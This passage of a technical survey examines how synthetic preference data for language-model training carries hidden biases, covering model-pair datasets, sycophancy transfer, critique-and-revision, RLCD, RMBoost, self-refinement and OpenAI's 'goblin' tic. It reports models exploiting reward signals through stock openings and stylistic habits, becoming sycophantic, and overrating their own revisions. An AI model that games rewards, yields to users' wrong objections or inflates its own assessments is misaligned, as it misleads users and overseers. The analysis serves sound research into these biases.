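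An average over the whole dataset can also hide a strong bias. Suppose the chosen model uses bold type in 70% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its stories, while the rejected model uses it in 20% of its mathematics answers and 70% of its stories. With equal numbers of each, both models use bold type 45% of the time, and the feature accuracy is 50%. Within mathematics, guessing that the answer with bold type was chosen is 75% accurate. Within stories, guessing that the answer without it was chosen is also 75% accurate. A language model can easily tell a mathematics question from a request for a story, so it can learn both rules.

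Curci and colleagues argue that drawing answers from many models weakens the bias, because a model with a given habit will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one. Their proof that feature accuracy then falls to 50% assumes that the labeller responds only to qualities a developer wants, such as correctness, and that those qualities are unrelated to the surface feature across the pool. If better models also write longer answers, a labeller that judges only those qualities will still choose longer answers. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

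The assumption about the labeller is hard to accept for an ordinary judge, because judges respond strongly to length, lists and flattery. Suppose model A uses bold type in 80% of its answers and model B in 30%. If each model writes the chosen answer half the time, bold type appears in 55% of both chosen and rejected answers, and the feature accuracy is 50%. If a judge that favours bold type picks A's answer 60% of the time, bold type appears in 60% of chosen answers and 50% of rejected ones, and the feature accuracy is 55%, still far below the 75% that results when A always wins.

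This example has only two models, and the bias disappears when their roles are balanced. In the formula, having the same models write on both sides of the label removes the bias. A larger pool makes this easier to arrange but doesn't guarantee it.

### Five single pairs against a judged dataset

To test the size rule, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts, had two models write new answers to all of them, and always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs of models. Each training run lasted 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step. The runs used a version of the DPO loss that divides an answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so a long answer can't build up a large implicit reward just by having more tokens.

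The table shows how far each dataset moved the average score of OLMo 2 1B on four benchmarks, which was 38.75% before preference training.

| Who wrote the chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer longer | Median extra length (characters) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.25% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.67 |
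| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B | 86.96% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 1B | 47.72% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 1B | 43.84% | −8 | −0.44 |

The five single pairs changed the score by −0.14 points on average, compared with +4.80 for the judged set. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the two Qwen3 pairs had a heavy length bias and gave the best results of the five, while the pair with the most even lengths gave the worst.

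Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other surface differences. They took answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and recorded 11 style features for each, such as bold type, bullets, a boxed result or a line that begins with "answer:". They left length out. They then used a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by these features alone. Its AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can become.

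AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% is no better than chance. For a single yes-or-no feature, it equals feature accuracy. A feature found in 80% of chosen answers and 14% of rejected ones would give 83%. A value of 100% means style alone separates the two sets perfectly. Both results come from one kind of prompt, and without the same measurement on the judged dataset, they don't show how much better a pool of writers does.

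Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. During training, it was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the judged set, averaged over models, pairs and training settings, yet benchmark scores improved less. This suggests that the models learned something easy, and Curci and colleagues interpret it as reward hacking on the writers' habits.

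Differences in answer quality, rather than style, may explain part of the gap. Curci and colleagues treat the difference in quality as the same in both datasets, but it probably wasn't, because they replaced all the answers. An answer from Qwen3-32B may be better than one from Qwen3-0.6B in obvious ways that are legitimate to learn. A judge also chooses inconsistently between similar answers, and no model can predict those choices well. Both effects would raise reward accuracy for single pairs, even if style played no part.

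The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model, also complicates the comparison. High rates often damaged models trained on single pairs, so Curci and colleagues added lower ones to their search for those datasets. This was fair to the single pairs, but a model trained at a very low rate stays close to where it started. Some of the near-zero changes may mean that the best available setting barely changed the model.

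### Nine writers and no judge

If the biases come from the writers' habits, using more writers should reduce them even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on mathematics, programming and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random and one model from each. The higher-tier model wrote the chosen answer.

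They trained four models on these pairs and compared the results with the judged set and the average of the five single pairs. The first three columns of numbers give their average changes on seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The last two give these averages without IFEval.

| Trained model | Judged set | Single pairs | Nine writers | Single pairs, no IFEval | Nine writers, no IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
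| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Three of the four models did better with data from nine writers than with data from the average single pair of writers. Mistral-7B did not, although its IFEval score rose by 2.28 points. All four did much worse with the nine-writer data than with the judged set. Mistral gained little from any of the data, and it did at least as well with two of the single pairs as with the judged set.

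Much of the improvement comes from IFEval, where the nine-writer data raised Qwen1.5-4B by 9.11 points. That model did worse on the other six benchmarks, so the evidence for diversity as a general remedy comes from two models out of four. IFEval was also one of the tests used to sort the models into tiers. Curci and colleagues rightly say that this leaks no test questions, since the scores only determined which model wrote which answer. But the chosen answers therefore came from models that are good at following instructions, and the rejected ones from models that are worse at it. On IFEval, the three models in the top tier score between 71% and 77%, and those in the bottom tier between 16% and 47%. Training on that contrast could improve instruction following whether or not the variety of writers helped.

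The experiment therefore changed both the ranking rule and the number of models. A cleaner test would keep the quality difference constant and vary only the number of models on each side.

The design also leaves some of the bias in place. Models from the top tier never write a rejected answer and models from the bottom tier never write a chosen one. Only the middle tier appears on both sides, a third of the time on each, and its habits cancel. What remains is roughly

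$$p_c-p_r=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{bottom}})$$

If the top tier uses bold type in 70% of its answers and the bottom tier in 40%, the difference is 30 points and the feature accuracy is 65%. Using several models in each tier cancels the quirks of any single model, such as an unusual way of marking the final answer, but it doesn't remove habits that strong models share and weak ones lack. Variety within a tier is also weak evidence of whether the trained model will give varied answers to the same prompt.

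### Two studies that disagree

Geng and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models matched a judged dataset, but Curci and colleagues found that such data fell far short. Different benchmarks don't explain the disagreement, because Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 pair raised Tülu by about nine points on average on versions of the four tests that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo 2 1B.

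The studies differ in almost everything else, including the model being trained, the prompts, the pairs and the loss. Curci and colleagues trained models of one to eight billion parameters, and the smallest showed the largest contrast between single pairs and judged data. Geng and colleagues got the same result with models of seven and eight billion parameters. They also found that training Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 72B to answers from the 32B or 14B model made it worse. They suspect that this happens when both answers are much better than anything the model being trained can write, because DPO may then lower the probability of good text. A one-billion-parameter model that learns from Gemma 2 27B and 9B is in a similar position, but one that learns from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B is not, and it improved by only half a point.

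In one experiment, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. It agreed with the size rule, preferring the 3B model's answer, on 80.5% of pairs. Reversing the other 19.5% shrinks any difference that the two models' habits create between chosen and rejected answers to about 61% of its original size, provided the reversals are unrelated to the habit. If such habits were holding back the model trained on these pairs, the judge's labels should have improved it. Its average score was 62.9 with the judge's labels and 63.4 with the size rule.

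The model trained on the judge's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer on AlpacaEval, and Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's preference for long answers was the cause. The judge seems to have added a length bias here that the size rule lacked. The larger model's answers were shorter on average than the smaller one's, at 709 tokens to 776, although that may only be because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. Curci and colleagues threw away answers that hit the limit, which may partly explain why their Qwen pairs look so different.

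### Reversing the labels

Curci and colleagues never removed a stylistic difference and retrained, because the relevant features vary with the kind of prompt and nobody can list them in advance. Their evidence that the writers' habits cause the poor results is therefore indirect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a different trait, sycophancy, more directly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

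Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy rate was 12% before preference training and 32% after it. The preference data contained 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answer was chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs, so that the smaller model's answers were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B's own rate is 22.5 times that of Qwen3-0.6B.

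The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the difference came from which answers were labelled as chosen. Swapping the labels also trains the model to prefer the weaker writer in every other respect. But in 15 further datasets from different pairs of models, Blank and colleagues found that the more sycophantic the chosen writer was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the size rule favours sycophancy by default.

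The training answers are rarely sycophantic. A separate judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of chosen answers and 6.41% of rejected ones. The formula gives a feature accuracy of 50.2% for these figures, with the rejected answers agreeing more often. A developer who checked the dataset for this feature would have found nothing wrong. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Adding more fixed pairs made the trained model more sycophantic, and about 75,000 were enough to match the finished preference-trained model.

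Judged pairs from the pool had less than half the effect of the full dataset. The same contrast appeared with Tülu 3 8B. Its original judged data slightly lowered the sycophancy rate, while new answers to the same prompts from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B more than doubled it. Here too, the writers and the ranking rule changed together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pool from that of the judge. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy for the two sides, and suggest a judged pool as the realistic way to do this. Developers can match the two sides only on traits that someone has measured.

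## Pairs made in several steps: critique, revision and conditioned answers

When one model samples both answers from the same prompt, no difference in authorship can identify the chosen one. Such a difference appears when the model writes the answers under different instructions, as in methods where it writes an answer and then improves it, or writes one good answer and one deliberately bad one. If the instruction also determines which answer is labeled as chosen, every habit it brings out predicts the label, whether or not that habit makes the answer better.

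### Critique and revision

Suppose someone asks a model, "How can I fall asleep faster?", and it replies, "Have a glass of wine and take a sleeping pill." A developer asks the model to point out anything harmful in this answer, and the model writes that alcohol makes sleeping pills more dangerous. The developer then asks for a rewrite and gets "Never combine alcohol with sleeping pills. Keep a regular bedtime, and see a doctor if you still can't sleep."

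A pair with the revision as the chosen answer teaches a model to avoid dangerous advice, but also to open with a warning, mention doctors and write nearly twice as many words. If 70% of the revisions in a dataset and 10% of the first answers contain a warning, a model can identify the chosen answer 80% of the time from the warning alone, by the formula for feature accuracy.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced a critique-and-revision procedure of this kind, but they did not build preference pairs from it. In the first of their two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, then critiqued and revised each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

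The preference pairs come from the second stage, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt and another language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These AI labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, were used to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. A developer who marks a revision as better than its original is therefore using the first stage for a new purpose.

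Bai and colleagues scored first answers and revisions with reward models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. This suggests that always labelling the revision as better would reward the loss of helpfulness along with the gain in harmlessness. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, so a pair made from a third and a fourth revision might differ mainly in wording.

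The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. Most of the gain seems to have come from the request to rewrite, so the fact that a critique looks sensible is weak evidence that it caused the improvement. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list of principles to make the revisions more varied, but they did not measure this.

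### Opposite prompts for the two answers

In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a model writes both answers from scratch, under opposite prompts. For the question about falling asleep, one prompt describes the assistant as "giving a helpful response" and the other as "giving an unhelpful response". The first might produce "Keep a regular bedtime and avoid caffeine after lunch", and the second "Just close your eyes." The program marks the first answer as chosen without comparing them. A reward model learns from these pairs, and reinforcement learning then uses its scores to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta.

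Yang and colleagues recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the answers differ in little besides the intended quality. Similar prompts can't guarantee this, because the model may associate unhelpful answers with short ones. An early version of their harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness more often. During training, the model soon learned to raise its reward by opening most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions.

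The baseline for the method was ordinary self-judging, in which a model judges two answers to the same prompt. Both methods trained LLaMA-7B on pairs from either a 7B or a 30B model. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the trained model's answers.

| | Requests for help | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before training | 79 | 159 |
| Judged pairs from the 7B model | 35 | 55 |
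| Opposite prompts, 7B model | 118 | 116 |
| Judged pairs from the 30B model | 85 | 89 |
| Opposite prompts, 30B model | 108 | 139 |

(The untrained model's outlines were long mainly because bad formatting carried them to the token limit.) Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may serve these tasks better on average, which is plausible, but the difference in length makes their comparisons harder to interpret. With pairs from the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the opposite-prompt model on 85% of requests for help, but that model's answers were more than three times as long as the competing model's.

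GPT-4 did not always prefer the longer output. With pairs from the 30B model, GPT-4 preferred the opposite-prompt model's outlines only 36% of the time, although they were 57% longer. Human raters slightly preferred them.

Yang and colleagues also measured diversity as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct, using at most the first 20 words of each answer. On harmlessness prompts, the opposite-prompt model trained on 7B pairs scored 42.5%, compared with 77.2% for the self-judging version and 74.0% before training. They attribute the drop to refusals, often appropriate ones, that repeated the same wording. The training pairs were about equally diverse, at 72.6% for opposite prompts and 71.6% for self-judging, so a method can produce a much more repetitive model even when its pairs are as varied as another's.

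The drop did not appear on requests for help or outlines, or with pairs from the 30B model. These figures also pool answers to different prompts, so they reflect stock openings better than response diversity.

### A second answer written to order

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the first answer before it writes the second. Suppose the first answer to the sleep question is "Keep a regular bedtime and avoid caffeine after lunch." The program sets in advance that the second answer should be worse, and gives the model the question, the first answer and a list of qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The model picks a few of these and writes an answer that falls short on them, perhaps just "Keep a regular bedtime." If the second answer is meant to be better, the model might add advice about light and noise.

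Asking the model for worse revisions as well as better ones removes some biases. Suppose 30% of second answers open with "To be clear", because the model is reacting to an earlier text, and 6% of first answers do. If the second answer is always the chosen one, picking the answer with the phrase, and guessing at random when both or neither have it, is right 62% of the time. If half the requests are for a better answer and half for a worse one, the phrase appears in 18% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. Length bias remains if the model improves answers by adding to them and worsens them by leaving things out, because the chosen answer is then longer in both cases.

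Shen and colleagues found such a length difference. For a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they divided the length of each chosen answer by the length of the rejected one, and compared these ratios across *RMBoost*, RLCD and real preference data. The most common ratio was above 1 for both synthetic methods. The *RMBoost* ratios were closer to those in the real data, but Shen and colleagues show this only in a histogram and give no average.

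The comparison also favoured *RMBoost*'s own method. For this dataset, the prompt for its first answer specified a length close to that of a reference answer, while the RLCD prompts did not mention length. The RLCD prompts also gave long and quite different descriptions of good and bad answers, although Yang and colleagues had advised keeping the two prompts alike.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. Shen and colleagues compute a factor β for every pair, which shows how far the generation method departs from ordinary sampling. Once the terms for the labels cancel, it is

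$$\beta=\frac{\Pr(y_2\mid x,\,y_1,\,l,\,I)}{\Pr(y_2\mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the first and second answers, l is the label decided in advance and I is the editing instruction. If the second answer has a probability of 0.02 with the instruction and 0.01 without it, β is 2. The median was closer to 1 for *RMBoost* than for RLCD, so its answers were closer to what the model would ordinarily write. (RLCD's factor multiplies two such ratios, because both of its answers come from special prompts.)

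The values also had a wider range for *RMBoost*, which means that the editing instruction changed the probability of some answers much more than others. Shen and colleagues take the wider range as a sign of more diverse answers, but that doesn't follow, because β would be 1 for every pair if the instruction had no effect, however varied the answers were. Comparing several answers to the same prompt would be a more direct test of diversity.

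The *RMBoost* pairs did somewhat better than the RLCD pairs as training data. Shen and colleagues trained four reward models on a mixture of real and synthetic pairs and tested how often they predicted the preferred answer in the real data. *RMBoost* beat RLCD by 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points on the Wikipedia questions. On two other datasets, the advantage was 0 to 1.6 points. Shen and colleagues credit part of this advantage to the closer match in length, so some of it may come from the reward models learning how strongly the test labels follow length.

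They also tried using an existing reference answer as the chosen one and generating only a worse answer to pair with it. In this version, the differences between the reference answers and the model's worse versions don't cancel out, so every one of them predicts the label. Accuracy still rose on two of the three datasets. The higher quality of the chosen answers may have outweighed the bias, or the test data may have had the same bias.

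### Large and small differences by construction

Length alone can predict a constructed label almost perfectly. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared rubric scores with preference judgements, used outputs of deliberately different quality. The higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, but human judges preferred it in only 66.9%. A reward model could therefore match the intended labels far more often than people do just by counting words. The longer outputs may really have been better, so the labels could still be correct, and *JudgmentBench*'s analysis could not separate length bias from substance.

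A narrow edit leaves less room for such differences. *VaPR* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, makes each rejected answer by editing targeted parts of a chosen one. Among answers of more than 100 tokens, its pairs were closer in length and wording than pairs from other methods. But similar answers can still differ in a consistent way. If every edit inserted the word "approximately", that word would always identify the rejected answer, even though the two answers were nearly identical.

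### Ten rounds of self-refinement

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model decides for itself whether each revision of its answer is an improvement. The model wrote an answer, listed the errors in it, and wrote a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if the model scored it higher in its own feedback. They repeated this for ten rounds.

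The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The main task was translating 100 sentences per language into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The other two tasks were solving mathematics problems and writing a text that included about 30 given concepts.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average of the model's score minus the true score. A translation loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so scores run from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. In place of human scores, they usually used scores from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference, adjusted to the same scale.

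The second measure, distance skewness, shows whether the errors lean to one side. Let a and b be any two errors in the model's scores, where an error may also be paired with itself. With averages taken over all such pairings,

$$\text{skewness}=1-\frac{\text{average of }|a-b|}{\text{average of }|a+b|}$$

Errors of −2 and +2 balance, so their skewness is 0, while two errors of +2 have a skewness of 1. Errors can be lopsided even when their average is near zero, and the second measure detects this.

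For Yoruba, a graduate student also scored 50 translations per model before refinement and 50 after the tenth round.

| | Self-bias before | Self-bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The translations did not measurably improve by the human scores. In one example, GPT-4 first translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. The human rater and GPT-4 itself both scored this translation −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 mainly replaced "At this point" with "Presently", "without diabetes" with "non-diabetic" and "added" with "elaborated". It then gave the translation a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

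If a developer marked the later version as chosen, a model trained on this pair would learn which synonyms to prefer but nothing about mice. Fluency and understandability did rise over the rounds on another automatic metric, so the chosen answers in such a dataset would also tend to read more smoothly than the rejected ones without being more accurate.

Part of the growth in bias may come from the rule for accepting revisions. Suppose every version of a translation is equally good and the model's scores are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of three points. After ten rounds, the rule has kept the version with the highest of 11 scores, and that score is on average 4.8 points too high. By comparison, GPT-4's bias grew by 6.5 points. Random error can't explain its initial bias of 8.1 points, but it makes the growth weaker evidence that a model favours its own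 style.

Xu and colleagues tested style more directly by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations. Quality fell, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements, and the bias of all three rose. Because each model scored its own paraphrases, a general preference for polished English could produce the same result.

Refinement helped with the concept-writing task, where the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's texts that contained every required concept rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. The model's own estimate rose faster, however, and the real gains then levelled off. The revisions may have worked better here because a missing word is easier to notice than a mistranslated one.

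For translation, outside feedback changed the outcome. A separate model, InstructScore, gave the three models the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Over five rounds, BLEURT scores improved for all three, and the feedback overestimated quality less than the models' own feedback had. In the example about the mice, the human score went from −11 to −2 and then −1. But InstructScore had access to the reference translation, so the experiment shows what accurate feedback can do. An outside judge without the reference might not have helped as much.

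### Adding a judge after the answers exist

Automatic labels are wrong whenever the model fails to follow its instruction. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection to RLCD, noting that a model may misunderstand a prompt or happen to write a good answer when told to write a bad one. To address this, the paper has the model score both answers after writing them.

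Yang and colleagues had tested a similar step, in which they kept the answers from their opposite prompts but had the model that wrote them judge which was better. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the automatic labels to the one trained on the judge's labels.

| | Answers written and judged by the 7B model | Answers written and judged by the 30B model |
|---|---|---|
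| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Requests for help | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The 7B model was much better at writing contrasting responses than at recognising a contrast between finished ones. With the 30B model, the judge's labels were about as good as the written contrasts for requests for help and clearly better for outlines. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so a judging step should now be more useful than in the left-hand column.

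A judge can also filter pairs, keeping only those where its verdict matches the automatic label. Shen and colleagues found that this removed about 25% of *RMBoost* pairs and under 5% of RLCD pairs. They suggest that RLCD pairs are easier to judge because RLCD changes only one quality at a time, but their RLCD prompts listed several. Another explanation may be that *RMBoost* shows the model the original answer when it writes the worse one, so the two are more alike. Without the filter, one reward model's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the Wikipedia questions, by 1.2 on a second dataset and not at all on a third, so many of the discarded pairs may have been harmless.

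The filter can make a length bias worse. Suppose the revision is the longer answer in 70% of pairs and its length is unrelated to its quality. A judge biased toward long answers accepts 90% of the longer revisions and 50% of the shorter ones. Out of 100 pairs, the filter keeps 63 with a longer revision and 15 with a shorter one. It discards 22 pairs, about as many as in *RMBoost*, and raises the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen from 70% to 81%. If nearly every revision shares a habit, such as opening with a warning, the filter would barely reduce how often it appears.

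Judges can also introduce stock phrases. When Bai and colleagues trained a model for too long on pairs labelled by an AI judge rather than by a revision step, it began to tell people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles so that the judge avoided choosing overreactive or accusatory answers seemed to help.

An automatic label treats a barely improved revision like a complete rewrite, whereas a judge can show uncertainty by assigning, for example, a 60% probability that the first answer is better. Bai and colleagues got much better results from such probabilities than from all-or-nothing labels. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% reduced the problem.

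A model that filters its own revisions can still accept its own errors, as the judges did in tests by Pombal and colleagues. GPT-4 would have kept its last translation about the rats, but a judge with the reference translation would probably have rejected the pair.

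## How OpenAI's models came to overuse the word goblin

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add both words to the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched that month. Most of the uses were metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives examples such as "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins".

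OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces its models' overuse of the word "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a standing instruction to their conversations. The instruction for the "Nerdy" personality described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". When the word "goblin" became even more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the word's mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest, although a third of its mentions came from outside the personality.

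The instruction could explain some of this, but mentions had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher, in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

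That percentage is the share of datasets in which creature words raised the score, whether slightly or a great deal. It shows that the preference was widespread, but not how strong it was.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked mentions during training with and without the instruction, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per 1,000 answers with the instruction, they might have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 without it, an increase that would be easy to miss.

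The post describes a feedback loop. Playful answers earn high rewards, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

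OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company relied on an instruction in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

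An instruction like this hides the habit without removing it, and the post includes a command for running Codex without the instruction. Filtering the training data addresses the cause more directly, but a word-based filter can delete legitimate mentions of pigeons and, like Kimi K2's rules against praise, can miss verbal habits that nobody has listed.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

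OpenAI measured how often the words appeared, where they were concentrated, which answers the reward favoured and how the two rates rose during training. It also found the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It inferred the cause from these findings, writing that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other answers.

This reading is plausible, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward, but the post reports no such test. The post also doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, so it is unclear how much of that model's habit came from them.

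The post also does not say what produced the reward scores. They could have come from a reward model or from a judge with written instructions, and the post does not say that the model graded its own answers. Mother Jones attributes the high rankings to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not say this either. The post mentions preference data only when it says that a tic can spread if developers reuse rewarded answers in fine-tuning or preference data. The incident is good evidence that a scorer can favor a word without its developers intending it, but it is not a confirmed case of self-judging or of biased preference pairs.

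For comparison, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on its own scores. The model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times, with two wordings of the request for a score, and each run produced a somewhat different style. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and one began to describe its own answers as complete and well structured. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, so chance seems to have played a large part in which quirk each model developed. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately.

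### How a small preference takes over

An invented example shows how repeated selection can turn a slight preference into a large loss of diversity. Suppose a model writes only two types of answer, long and short, which are equally good. In each round, the model writes two answers to every prompt and a judge picks one. The next model reproduces the mix of answers the judge picked.

Let p be the share of long answers. Both answers are long in a share p² of the pairs, and one is long and the other short in a share 2p(1 − p). If the judge picks the long answer in 60% of these mixed pairs, the new share is

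$$p' = p^2 + 0.6\cdot 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

| Round | Share of long answers | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 73.6% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 89.0% | 0.50 |
| 15 | 96.0% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 98.7% | 0.10 |

The judge is no more biased in the last round than in the first. After two rounds, the share of long answers has risen by ten percentage points, but entropy has fallen by only 3%. A developer who checked diversity then could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

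The same formula describes the growth of a rare feature, such as an unusual word. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the share grows by almost 20% per round. A word found in one answer in 1,000 would reach about 3.7% of answers after 20 rounds. At this rate, a rise of 175% would take between five and six rounds. A large rise therefore doesn't require a strong preference for the word, although OpenAI's training works differently and these figures don't estimate what happened there.

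Feature accuracy would barely show the preference for the word. In the first round, the word would appear in 0.12% of chosen answers and 0.08% of rejected ones, for a feature accuracy of 50.02%. The ratio of the two shares is more informative, because chosen answers would contain it 1.5 times as often as rejected ones.

Short answers can disappear from a finite dataset, even though their share in the formula never reaches zero. If the next model learned from only 200 answers after round 20, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them was short. Without another source of data, the model would then have no examples from which to relearn how to write short answers.

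*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found this kind of loss in simulations with a mixture of common and rare components. The selection rule favoured samples close to a verifier's reference data. When new samples replaced the old ones in each round, the rarest component vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and nearly vanished at 500. The component shrank but survived when the simulation added new samples to the old ones instead.

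### A bonus for likely answers

A preference for length favours long answers whether they are common or rare, but a judge can also prefer whatever the model is already likely to write. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few answers. Drawing on psychology, the paper attributes the bias to people's tendency to like text that is familiar and easy to process.

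They write the reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus proportional to its log-probability under the reference model (a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out):

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here α sets the strength of the bias. As the derivation of the implicit reward showed, the best model for a given reward multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β). The bonus contributes e^((α/β) log π_ref), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. Combining the two gives

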